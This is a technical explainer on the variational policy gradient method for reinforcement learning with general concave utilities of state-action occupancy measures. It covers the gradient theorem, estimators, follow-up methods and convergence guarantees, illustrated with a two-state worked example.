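# Variational policy gradient for reinforcement learning with general utilities

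## Stating an objective as a utility of visit frequencies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. In the standard version, the environment returns a number, the reward, after every action, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. Some goals are not stated as a total of rewards. An engineer may want a robot to cover a building evenly, to move through it as a human guide did, or to earn reward while keeping wear below a limit. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, treated all of these as the problem of maximising a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They showed how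 to compute the gradient of this function and when following it leads to the best behaviour.

### From policies to visits

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting distribution ξ over the states, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and it is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives an event t steps ahead the weight γᵗ.

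Following a policy and counting its visits with these weights gives the occupancy measure:

λ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The entries of λ sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Some work, such as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), multiplies them by 1−γ so that they form a probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues leave λ unscaled and rescale only where they need proportions. For the states, these proportions are the visit shares d(s) = (1−γ) Σₐ λ(s, a), which sum to 1.

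For example, suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "go to 1" and "go to 2", which always succeed. The agent starts in state 1 with probability 0.8 and in state 2 with probability 0.2, and γ = 0.5, so λ sums to 2. The policy goes to 1 with probability p in both states. The start contributes 0.8 to state 1's total, and each later step t contributes 0.5ᵗ · p, which sums to p over all later steps. State 1's total is therefore 0.8 + p, and state 2's is 1.2 − p. At p = 0.5 the totals are 1.3 and 0.7, and dividing by 2 gives visit shares of (0.65, 0.35).

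Ordinary reinforcement learning is the linear case. If each visit to (s, a) pays r(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards is

⟨λ, r⟩ = Σ λ(s, a) · r(s, a)

because λ already holds the expected number of visits and their discounts. If state 1 pays 1 per visit and state 2 pays nothing, the sum is 0.8 + p, and the best choice is p = 1.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

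Σₐ λ(s, a) = ξ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · λ(s′, a′), where the second sum runs over all s′ and a′

At p = 0.5, the equation for state 1 is 1.3 = 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.65 + 0.35). Conversely, any λ ≥ 0 that satisfies these flow constraints comes from a policy, and dividing by each state's total recovers that policy: π(a | s) = λ(s, a) / Σ λ(s, a′). If a state's total is zero, the agent never goes there and the policy can choose any actions there. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions this case. It cannot arise in the two-state example because both states have a positive starting probability.

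Since the constraints are linear, the feasible occupancy measures form a polytope (a flat-sided solid), and the average of two feasible λ is also feasible. But averaging two occupancy measures is not the same as averaging two policies. For example, the average of the policies "always go to 1" and "always go to 2" is p = 0.5. The average of their occupancy measures has entries 0.9 and 0.4 in state 1 and 0.1 and 0.6 in state 2. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a policy that goes to 1 with probability 0.69 from state 1 and 0.14 from state 2.

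An agent could also produce that averaged λ by tossing a coin at the start and following one of the two policies from then on, but it would have to remember the result of the toss. The stationary policy just computed needs no memory. More generally, *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) restates a textbook result that every policy, however it uses the past, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. So if the objective depends only on λ, restricting the search to stationary policies does not lower the best achievable value.

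### The goals in the paper

A general utility F is any function of λ, and the task is to choose the policy whose λ maximizes F. Zhang and colleagues give examples for safety, exploration and imitation.

For safety, an agent should earn reward r while its expected discounted cost ⟨λ, c⟩ stays below a budget C. A logarithmic barrier replaces the hard limit:

F(λ) = ⟨λ, r⟩ + β log(C − ⟨λ, c⟩)

The second term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. In the two-state example, suppose each visit to state 1 gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, with C = 1.5 and β = 0.1. The best p is 1 without the barrier. Adding the barrier lowers it to 0.6, where the total for state 1 is 1.4. A smaller β would move this total closer to 1.5.

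For exploration without any reward, the utility is the entropy of the visit shares:

F(λ) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Entropy is largest when the shares are equal. It is 0.647 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum, log 2 ≈ 0.693, at p = 0.2, where the shares are (0.5, 0.5). The policy has to favour state 2 to make up for the starts in state 1.

A second exploration utility suits problems with too many states to count. Each state-action pair has a vector of features φ(s, a), and F is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ λ(s, a) φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ. This eigenvalue measures the agent's coverage of the direction in feature space it has explored least. If the features only mark which of the two states the agent is in, the matrix is diagonal with entries 0.8 + p and 1.2 − p. The smaller entry is largest at p = 0.2, the same answer as for entropy.

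For imitation, a demonstration supplies target visit shares μ, and the agent should keep its own shares close to them. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(d‖μ) = Σ d(s) log(d(s)/μ(s)), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The utility must therefore be

F(λ) = −KL(d‖μ)

Example 2.3 of the paper omits the minus sign, although the stated goal is to minimise the divergence. Zhang and colleagues include it in their conference slides. If the demonstrator spent 70% of the time in state 1, the correct utility is highest at p = 0.6, where the agent matches the demonstration exactly. Maximising the formula as printed gives p = 0, which means the agent never chooses state 1.

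### What happens to the Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward now and the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The split works because each visit adds the same reward regardless of what the agent does at other times. Under the entropy utility, a visit's contribution depends on how the agent spends the rest of its time. More time in state 1 lowers the entropy at p = 0.5, where that state already has 65% of the visits, but raises it at p = 0, where it has 40%. Because state 1 has no fixed value, the value function of the objective is undefined, and dynamic programming, which computes such values backwards from the future, cannot be applied. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) points out that Q-learning,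 a standard method that learns action values from the Bellman equation, fails "out of the box" for the same reason.

A general utility can also require a randomised policy. Maximising reward never does, because a linear function always has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, and the corners are occupancy measures of deterministic policies. In the two-state example, the best of the four deterministic policies for entropy always switches state. It has shares (0.6, 0.4) and entropy 0.673, but only a randomised policy reaches 0.693.

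This all applies to the objective itself. Value functions for ordinary rewards are still available, and the gradient theorem uses them with a reward that changes with the policy.

### Testing a utility for concavity

The optimality guarantee covers concave utilities. A utility is concave if its value at the average of any two occupancy measures is at least the average of its values at the two. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) calls the same class of problems "convex MDPs", because maximising a concave F is the same as minimising the convex function −F.

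A few rules are enough to show that most of these utilities are concave. Linear functions are concave, as are concave functions of linear functions, sums of concave functions, and the minimum of any family of linear functions. The log barrier is a concave function of a linear function. The smallest eigenvalue is a minimum of linear functions, since it equals the minimum of Σ λ(s, a) (φ(s, a)ᵀu)² over all unit vectors u. Entropy is concave because −x log x has a negative second derivative, −1/x, and the visit shares d are linear in λ. The negative KL divergence differs from entropy only by a linear term, so it is concave too. Entropy is strictly concave in d but not in λ, because the policy p = 0.5 and the coin-tossing agent have different occupancy measures with the same visit shares, and hence the same entropy.

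To show that a utility fails, two policies are enough. Take mean minus variance, the classic way to express dislike of risk in finance, and apply it to the per-step reward, meaning the reward of a state-action pair drawn with probability (1−γ)λ(s, a). Write m = (1−γ)⟨λ, r⟩ for its mean. Its variance is (1−γ)⟨λ, r²⟩ − m², so

mean − variance = m − (1−γ)⟨λ, r²⟩ + m²

The first two terms are linear in λ, and the last is convex because it is the square of a linear function. With a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the expression reduces to d(1)². "Always go to 2" has d(1) = 0.4 and scores 0.16, while "always go to 1" has d(1) = 0.9 and scores 0.81. The utility is not concave, because the average of these scores is 0.485 but the average occupancy measure has d(1) = 0.65 and scores 0.4225.

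In Appendix A of the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues remark that certain variance penalties can be written as concave functions of the occupancy measure, citing Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*. The abstract of that work mentions only nonlinear programs in the state-action frequencies. However, four of the same five researchers had already classed the per-step variance as a non-convex risk in Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, and this is algebraically correct. The remark does not hold for variance around the policy's own mean, though it would hold for a penalty on squared distance from a fixed target, since (r − target)² is just another cost and its expectation is linear in λ.

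A problem that fails the test may still be solvable. In *On Finding Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Chains*, Huang and Kallenberg (1994) solved several mean-variance problems of this per-step kind, which the guarantee for gradient ascent does not cover, by reducing them to a family of linear problems.

### Risk that the visits do not record

Many risk measures depend on the distribution of the return, which is the total discounted reward of a single run. They are not functions of λ, because λ determines only the mean of that distribution. Examples are the variance of the return, its value at risk (a chosen percentile), and its conditional value at risk, or CVaR (the average return over the worst few per cent of runs).

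Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example that shows the difference. An agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, and then chooses whether its second reward is 0 or 1. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1 and the variance is zero. If it instead ignores the first reward and tosses a fair coin, it visits every state and takes every action just as often in expectation, but its total may be 0, 1 or 2 and the variance is 1/2. The two-state example shows a smaller effect. With a reward of 1 in state 1, the agent that tosses a coin once at the start has a return variance of 0.410, and the stationary policy with the same λ has 0.424.

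Among stationary policies alone, λ determines the policy, and the policy and the transition probabilities together determine the distribution of returns, so a utility of λ can depend on that distribution. But such a utility changes with the environment's transition probabilities, and stationary policies would no longer suffice, as the agent that remembers its first reward shows. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that the known formulas for the variance do not lead to convex problems, and they prove that finding a policy with a given mean and a bounded variance of total reward is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

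λ doesn't capture how visits vary from run to run. In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) proved that the distribution of single-run occupancies yields the full distribution of returns for any fixed reward function. Another approach includes the cost accumulated so far in the state and works with occupancy measures on the larger state space, as *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) does for average value at risk, another name for CVaR. This makes the problem much larger.

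One can also apply CVaR to the per-step reward, which makes it a function of the occupancy measure λ. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) do this in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* and write the risk measure as a maximum over linear functions of λ. Such a maximum is convex, so this version fails the concavity test, as the variance did.

Even with a well-behaved utility like entropy, F(λ) is the utility of the visit frequencies averaged over many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from the average utility of each run's visit frequencies. The two are equal for a linear objective but can differ widely for entropy. The coin-tossing agent scores 0.647 on the first and 0.347 on the second, because in half of its runs it never leaves its starting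 state. Someone who will deploy a robot only once should care about the second number.

### Where the formulation came from

Operations researchers worked with visit frequencies long before machine learning researchers did. Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein studied decision processes with constraints in 1965. Lodewijk Kallenberg later developed the linear-programming treatment and called objectives other than cumulative reward "non-standard". These methods assume a known model and a state space small enough to list.

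Hazan and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018 with maximum-entropy exploration. They showed that the entropy of the visit distribution is not concave in the policy, although it is concave in the distribution. Their algorithm maintains a mixture of policies. In each round it estimates the mixture's visit distribution and uses the gradient of the utility there as a temporary reward. A planner then finds a near-optimal policy for that reward, which the algorithm adds to the mixture with a small weight. For a smooth concave utility, about (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds bring the mixture within ε of the best possible value. Entropy is not smooth where a state's share of visits is near zero, so they optimise a slightly altered version of it.

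The method needs a planner that can nearly solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. It also needs an estimate of the visit distribution, which is hard to get when there are many states. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid both requirements and improve a single parameterised policy directly from sampled episodes.

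## Computing the gradient from sampled episodes

A parameterised policy π_θ computes its action probabilities from a vector of numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Gradient ascent moves θ in small steps in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For ordinary rewards, a standard theorem expresses that direction in a form the agent can estimate from experience. Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar theorem for general utilities.

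### The classical theorem and the chain rule

Write V(θ; r) = ⟨λ(θ), r⟩ for the expected discounted sum of rewards r under π_θ. The policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 2000, is

∇V(θ; r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ; r) · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here Q(s, a; r) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The gradient puts more weight on raising the probability of actions with a higher Q. The expectation is over episodes that the policy generates, so the agent can estimate it by averaging over sampled episodes, without knowing the transition probabilities. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, replaces Q with the discounted reward observed after the action.

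With a general utility there is no fixed r to put into Q. The chain rule still applies:

∇_θ F(λ(θ)) = Σ ∂F/∂λ(s, a) · ∇_θ λ(s, a), where the sum runs over all states and actions

Zhang and colleagues argue that neither factor is easy to estimate. The first depends on λ, and estimates of λ converge slowly when there are many states, so their method avoids computing λ explicitly.

### The Fenchel dual

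The route uses a second function, the Fenchel dual of F:

F*(z) = min over λ of [ ⟨λ, z⟩ − F(λ) ]

The argument z is a table with one number for each state and action, just like a reward. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which may be minus infinity.) For each z, the linear function ⟨λ, z⟩ − F*(z) lies on or above F everywhere. When F is concave, and under mild regularity conditions, the lowest of these linear functions at any λ equals F itself:

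F(λ) = min over z of [ ⟨λ, z⟩ − F*(z) ]

Where F is differentiable, the minimising z is ∇F(λ), the slope of the tangent at λ.

When F is the entropy of the visit shares and z depends only on the state, the dual is F*(z) = −Σ exp(−z(s)/(1−γ) − 1), summed over states. In the two-state example at p = 0.5, the tangent has slope z = (−0.285, 0.025), and F*(z) = −1. The linear function equals 1.3 × (−0.285) + 0.7 × 0.025 + 1 = 0.647, which is the entropy. Any other z gives a larger number. For example, z = (0, 0) gives 0.736.

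Two of the duals that Zhang and colleagues list in their supplement need correcting. For a linear utility ⟨λ, r⟩, they give F*(z) = 0 whenever z is a multiple of r, and plus infinity otherwise. By the definition, F*(z) is 0 only at z = r and minus infinity everywhere else. The minimum over z should be attained at z = r, but with the printed version it is minus infinity. Their dual for entropy sums over state-action pairs, so it belongs to the joint entropy of states and actions rather than the entropy of the visit shares. In the two-state example, the two entropies happen to have the same derivative at p = 0.5. At p = 0.2, where the entropy of the visit shares is at its maximum and has derivative 0, the joint entropy has derivative 1.386.

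### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that F is concave and continuously differentiable around λ(θ), and that ∇V(θ; z) exists for every z. The Variational Policy Gradient Theorem is then

∇_θ F(λ(θ)) = lim(δ→0⁺) argmaxₓ min_z { V(θ; z) + δ ∇V(θ; z)ᵀx − F*(z) − (δ/2)‖x‖² }

The vector x, which has the same length as θ, is a candidate direction for changing the policy, and δ is a small step size. This is a saddle-point problem because it maximises over one variable while minimising over another. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier saddle-point versions of the classical theorem covered only ordinary rewards.

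The proof begins with the minimum over z. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of λ with respect to θ. Since V(θ; z) = ⟨λ, z⟩, its gradient satisfies ∇V(θ; z)ᵀx = ⟨Jx, z⟩, and the expression in braces becomes

⟨λ + δJx, z⟩ − F*(z) − (δ/2)‖x‖²

By the duality formula, minimising over z turns the first two terms into the utility F(λ + δJx), where δJx is the slight shift in λ that a small step in direction x would cause.

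Next comes the maximum over x of F(λ + δJx) − (δ/2)‖x‖². Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by δ gives

x = Jᵀ∇F(λ + δJx)

As δ goes to 0, the shift vanishes and x tends to Jᵀ∇F(λ), the gradient given by the chain rule. This step requires x to stay bounded. Zhang and colleagues ensure this by bounding the entries of z, which also bounds x, and then showing that the bound has no effect when δ is small.

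In the two-state example, solving the saddle-point problem for entropy at p = 0.5 gives x = −0.279 for δ = 0.1 and x = −0.306 for δ = 0.01. The limit as δ approaches 0 is −0.310.

### A reward that changes with the policy

For any fixed reward table z, Jᵀz is the ordinary policy gradient ∇V(θ; z). So the gradient of a general utility, Jᵀ∇F(λ), is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward z = ∇F(λ), held fixed during each gradient step. Zhang and colleagues call this z the "pseudo reward".

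For entropy, z(s) = −(1−γ)(log d(s) + 1), which is higher for states the agent visits less. At p = 0.5, the pseudo-reward is −0.285 in state 1 and 0.025 in state 2. With these pseudo-rewards held fixed, V is (0.8 + p) × (−0.285) + (1.2 − p) × 0.025, and its derivative in p is −0.310. Differentiating the entropy directly gives ½ log(0.35/0.65), which is also −0.310. The classical theorem gives the same value, because going to state 1 instead of state 2 lowers Q by 0.155 from either state, the discounted number of decisions is 2, and 2 × (−0.155) = −0.310.

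The agent should therefore lower p. As p falls, the two pseudo-rewards converge, and at p = 0.2 both are −0.153 and the gradient is zero. If the agent kept maximising the initial pseudo-reward, it would overshoot and reach p = 0, so it has to recompute z after every step.

The log barrier has the pseudo-reward

z = r − βc / (C − ⟨λ, c⟩)

The factor β/(C − ⟨λ, c⟩) is a penalty per unit of cost, and it rises as the expected cost ⟨λ, c⟩ approaches the limit C. In the earlier example with C = 1.5 and β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6 it is 1, which cancels the reward of 1, so the gradient is zero at the best policy. The penalty depends on λ only through the expected cost, which the agent can estimate as the average cost of its episodes, so the agent avoids the difficulty of estimating λ entry by entry.

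For the smallest-eigenvalue utility, the pseudo-reward is (φ(s, a)ᵀv)², where v is the unit eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues tie for smallest, F has several tangents and therefore no gradient, so the theorem does not apply. In the two-state example, this tie occurs at the best policy, p = 0.2.

### Algorithm 1 and its error

To estimate the gradient, the agent runs n episodes of K steps with its current policy. Algorithm 1 in the supplement then starts from z = 0 and x = 0, repeatedly draws a state-action pair (s, a) from these episodes, and makes two updates with step sizes α and κ:

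z ← clip[ z − (α/(1−γ)) · 1(s, a) + α ∇F*(z) ]

x ← x + κ [ Σ Q(s, a′; z) ∇π_θ(a′ | s) − x ], where the sum runs over all actions a′

The symbol 1(s, a) stands for a table with a 1 at the drawn pair and 0 elsewhere. If step t of an episode is drawn with weight γᵗ, then 1(s, a)/(1−γ) equals λ on average. The first update therefore moves z downhill on ⟨λ, z⟩ − F*(z) until it settles where ∇F*(z) = λ, or equivalently z = ∇F(λ). Clipping keeps every entry of z within a fixed range. The second update makes x a running average of the policy gradient for the current z. As written, x settles at 1−γ times the true gradient (−0.155 in the example) unless Q includes the missing factor of 1/(1−γ). The missing factor changes the length of the step but not its direction.

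The update of z leaves out the term with δ and x, because it vanishes as δ goes to 0. So in practice the saddle-point problem splits into learning the pseudo-reward and computing an ordinary policy gradient for it.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of the estimate, assuming that the saddle-point problem on the sampled episodes is solved exactly:

E‖error‖² ≤ O( G²(ℓ² + L²ℓ*²) / (n(1−γ)⁴) + G²L² / (n(1−γ)⁶) ) + O(γᴷ)

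The last term comes from cutting episodes off after K steps. The rest falls as 1/n, so the root-mean-square error falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second term by a million. That term disappears for a linear utility, because L is then zero.

The constants come from the conditions of the bound:

- F is defined for every table of real numbers, and the entries of ∇F are at most ℓ in size whenever the entries of λ have absolute values summing to at most 2/(1−γ).
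- ∇F changes by at most L times the change in λ.
- F* changes by at most ℓ* times the change in z, wherever it is finite and z is within a bounded range.
- The action probabilities change with θ at a rate of at most G.

The analysis also takes the Q values as known, though unbiased and bounded estimates would do.

Linear utilities and the negative squared distance from a target λ meet the conditions on F. The four nonlinear utilities that Zhang and colleagues use as their main examples do not, so the bound as stated doesn't cover them. Entropy and the negative KL divergence are undefined for negative shares, and their gradients grow without limit as a share approaches zero. The log barrier is undefined once the cost reaches the budget, and its gradient grows without limit as the cost approaches it. The smallest eigenvalue is defined everywhere, but its gradient jumps where the two smallest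 eigenvalues are equal.

For entropy, the gap is partly a technicality. In the two-state example, the starting distribution keeps state 1's share at 0.4 or more and state 2's at 0.1 or more, so ∇F is bounded over the real occupancy measures. But a sample can still miss a state. At p = 0.5, a single five-step episode has a 0.05 probability of never visiting state 2, which would make that state's estimated pseudo-reward infinite. Clipping z prevents this. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm does too, but slightly changes the objective.

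### The test on Frozen Lake

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimates on Frozen Lake, a small environment from OpenAI's Gym collection. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 16 squares, from a start square to a goal that gives a reward of 1. Some squares are holes, which end the episode with no reward. For experiments on safety, the researchers added penalized squares for the agent to avoid. The policy had one parameter for each state and action, 64 in all, and a softmax function converted each state's four parameters into action probabilities.

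They measured the cosine similarity between Algorithm 1's estimate and a reference gradient, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. To obtain the reference, they estimated both factors of the chain rule directly, using REINFORCE for the derivatives of λ and extra episodes for ∂F/∂λ. They had set this approach aside for large spaces, but it was feasible with 64 state-action pairs. The similarity approached 1 for every utility they tried, which supports the theorem but provides little evidence about larger problems.

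Algorithm 1 was also slow. One reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues objected that it converged more slowly than REINFORCE, which the researchers had run on ordinary rewards. Another found the entropy estimates particularly inefficient and noticed that the estimates for every utility except cumulative reward at first pointed away from the true gradient, possibly because x starts averaging policy gradients before z is close to the right pseudo-reward. A third reviewer could not see how to apply the theorem with an extremely large state space, which is a fair objection because z has as many entries as λ.

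### Counting visits instead

Three of the five researchers soon replaced the saddle-point problem with a plug-in estimator. In *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021) call estimating even one gradient by solving the saddle-point problem "highly nontrivial". With the plug-in estimator, the agent runs some episodes and averages its discounted visit counts to get an estimate λ̂. It then computes ẑ = ∇F(λ̂) and runs REINFORCE with ẑ as the reward. For example, if the sampled visit shares at p = 0.5 are (0.60, 0.40) instead of (0.65, 0.35), the pseudo-reward is (−0.245, −0.042). If the policy-gradient step adds no error of its own, the estimated derivative is −0.203 instead of −0.310, which has the right sign but is about a third too small.

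On sampled episodes, the saddle-point problem contains ⟨λ̂, z⟩ in place of ⟨λ, z⟩, so its exact solution as δ goes to 0 is z = ∇F(λ̂), which is the plug-in pseudo-reward. Under the conditions of the 2020 error bound, the saddle-point and plug-in estimators therefore give the same gradient estimate if they use the same Q values, and the bound covers both. The bound also weakens the original case against estimating λ. It does not depend explicitly on the number of states, because an imprecise λ̂ does little harm when ∇F changes slowly. This reasoning does not apply to entropy, because the sensitivity of its pseudo-reward is proportional to 1/d(s) and so grows as visits spread over more states.

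*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) presents the plug-in formula as a policy gradient theorem for any differentiable utility, concave or not. It proposes estimating λ and Q from the same episodes, and argues that λ should be no harder to estimate than Q because it is only a mean. This is reasonable for smooth utilities, but for entropy a small error in a rare state's share causes a large error in z. The paper does not prove a bound on sample complexity, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. Its printed algorithm also mistakenly updates a state's visit count from the count of the next state, whereas the flow constraints add up arrivals from previous states. In the two-state example at p = 0.2, with the correct starting distribution, this rule converges to totals of (1.12, 0.52) instead of (1, 1).

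Most of the progress since has been in reducing the noise of the estimates. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021) occasionally collect a large batch of episodes, and in between use small batches to estimate only how λ and the gradient have changed since the last step. This requires reweighting episodes from the new policy as if the old one had produced them, and the weights can become very large. Earlier methods assumed that the weights had bounded variance. The 2021 method caps the length of each step, which keeps consecutive policies similar and the weights bounded.

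The method needs about ε⁻³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy where the gradient has length at most ε. Standard REINFORCE methods for ordinary rewards need about ε⁻⁴. If the utility is concave and the parameterisation is flexible enough, about ε⁻² samples bring the policy's value within ε of the best possible. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 64-square version of Frozen Lake, maximising the sum over states of log(λ(s) + 0.125), where λ(s) is the total occupancy of state s. It reached higher values than the maximum-entropy algorithm of Hazan and colleagues.

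Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, simplified the method further. Their algorithm uses one episode per update and gives every step a preset length, so it needs neither large batches nor a cap. It also needs about ε⁻³ samples to reach a small gradient, and the number it needs to reach a near-optimal value can be arbitrarily close to ε⁻². For large finite spaces, they fit λ as a weighted sum of chosen features instead of counting each pair. This version needs about ε⁻⁴ samples to reach a small gradient, and an error remains if the features cannot represent λ well.

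The plug-in estimator is the better default when the agent can count visits or estimate the few totals that F depends on. It also works for utilities that are not concave. The mean-minus-variance example reduces to d(1)², whose derivative at p = 0.5 is 0.65. Its Fenchel dual is minus infinity for every z, so the saddle-point form fails. But with continuous states λ is no longer a finite table, and Barakat and colleagues point out that the derivative of F in the chain rule is then not well defined. The saddle-point form may still be useful for very large spaces if F is concave and F* has a simple formula. A neural network could represent z and be trained to minimise V(θ; z) − F*(z), with V averaged over sampled episodes, so the agent would not need to estimate λ. The network's approximation error would affect the gradient, and the 2020 bound does not account for it.

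## When gradient ascent finds the best policy

Gradient ascent stops at a stationary point, a policy from which no small change raises the objective to first order. If the objective is concave in the variables being adjusted, every stationary point is a global maximum. A concave utility is concave in λ, but gradient ascent adjusts the policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that concavity in λ still makes every stationary point a global maximum, under fairly strict conditions.

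### Hidden convexity

In the two-state example, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of going to state 1 from state 1 and from state 2. "Always stay" (p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0) gives state 1 a total of 1.6, and "always switch" (p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1) gives it 1.2. Averaging the two policies gives p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 and a total of 1.3, which is less than 1.4, the average of the two totals. If each visit to state 1 gives a reward of 1, the objective is this total, so even ordinary reward is not concave in the policy.

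Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives entries for going to 1 and going to 2 of 0.8 and 0.6 in state 1, and 0.4 and 0.2 in state 2. Dividing each entry by its state's total gives a policy with p₁ = 0.571 and p₂ = 0.667, which does reach 1.4.

Along the straight line between two policies, the objective can dip below the weighted average of its values at the two ends. A concave utility never dips below that average along the path that averages the policies' occupancy measures. This path is curved when drawn in terms of p₁ and p₂, which is why the convexity is "hidden". The idea predates the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. One reviewer of that paper thought it was already present in an abstract framework that Chu, Blanchet and Glynn had published in 2019, and was glad to see someone finally exploit it.

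### Why every stationary point is optimal

The theorem assumes that F is concave and continuous around the occupancy measures that the policy class can produce. It also assumes that

- each parameter vector θ gives a different λ, and both the set of allowed θ and the set of resulting λ are closed and convex;
- the derivatives of λ with respect to θ change at a limited rate;
- a small change in λ never requires a large change in θ: the parameters move at most B times as far as λ does.

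Any stationary point is then a global maximum.

To see why, suppose the current policy is not the best one. Moving its λ a small fraction w of the way to the best λ gives a mixture that some θ produces, because the set of λ is convex. Since the utility is concave, it rises by at least w times the gap between the best utility and the current one. The parameters move by at most a fixed multiple of w, so the gain per unit of movement does not vanish as w shrinks. The current policy therefore can't be stationary.

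For example, suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1 per visit and the agent always switches, for a total of 1.2. The best policy, "always go to 1", has a total of 1.8. Moving λ a fraction w of the way toward the best policy's λ raises the total by 0.6w, and for small w the only change to the policy is that p₁ rises to about 1.5w. The slope in p₁ is therefore 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, so gradient ascent will increase p₁.

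The theorem does not require F to have a gradient everywhere, so it covers the smallest-eigenvalue utility if "stationary" allows for the several tangents at a tie. But an algorithm with a fixed step size can fail to settle at such a point. With the one-parameter policy p from the earlier examples, this utility has slope 1 below p = 0.2 and slope −1 above it. Ascent from p = 0.25 with a step size of 0.1 alternates between 0.15 and 0.25.

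### How fast ascent converges

To get a convergence rate, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the gradient of the objective changes by at most M times the change in θ. The step size is 1/M, and after each step the algorithm moves θ to the nearest allowed value to keep the probabilities valid.

Let Δₖ be the shortfall from the best value after k steps. Because the gradient changes slowly, one step does at least as well as jumping to any other allowed θ, less a penalty of M times the squared length of the jump. Choose the θ that lies a fraction w of the way to the best λ. Its shortfall is at most (1−w)Δₖ, and the jump is at most wBD long, where D is the largest distance between two occupancy measures in the class. Hence

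Δₖ₊₁ ≤ (1−w)Δₖ + w²MB²D²

The best choice is w = Δₖ/(2MB²D²), which gives

Δₖ₊₁ ≤ Δₖ − Δₖ²/(4MB²D²)

(If this w is above 1, taking w = 1 brings the shortfall down far enough in a single step.) Taking reciprocals shows that 1/Δₖ grows by at least 1/(4MB²D²) per step, so

Δₖ ≤ 4MB²D²/(k+1)

For non-concave objectives in general, the standard guarantee is only that ascent approaches some stationary point, at a rate of 1/√k.

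The rate improves if F is strongly concave in λ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount σ in every direction. The curvature then adds a gain that cancels the penalty when w = 1/(1 + 2MB²/σ), and the shortfall shrinks by at least this fraction at every step. (The printed theorem has MB²/σ without the 2, but the algebra in the proof requires it. The correction at most doubles the number of steps.)

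Zhang and colleagues conclude that policy search with general utilities "can actually be easier" than with ordinary rewards, and they give utilities involving KL divergence as the example. This is true of a divergence between distributions over state-action pairs, but not of the entropy and KL utilities in their own examples. Those depend only on the visit shares of the states, so they are flat in some directions of λ, as we saw with the coin-tossing agent. In the two-state example, every policy with p₁ + p₂ = 0.4 has the maximum entropy. The theorem does not guarantee exponential convergence on such problems, but ascent may still converge exponentially. It does near the optimum in the two-state example, because entropy falls off quadratically on either side of the line of best policies.

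For tabular policies, where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, they derive a more explicit bound:

Δₖ ≤ 20·M·S / ((1−γ)²(k+1)) · maxₛ (d*(s)/ξ(s))²

S is the number of states, and d* is the share of its visits that the best policy makes to each state. The last factor is large if the best policy often visits a state that is rarely the starting state. If all S states are equally likely to be the starting state, this factor can reach S², and the whole bound then grows as S³, not counting any growth in M.

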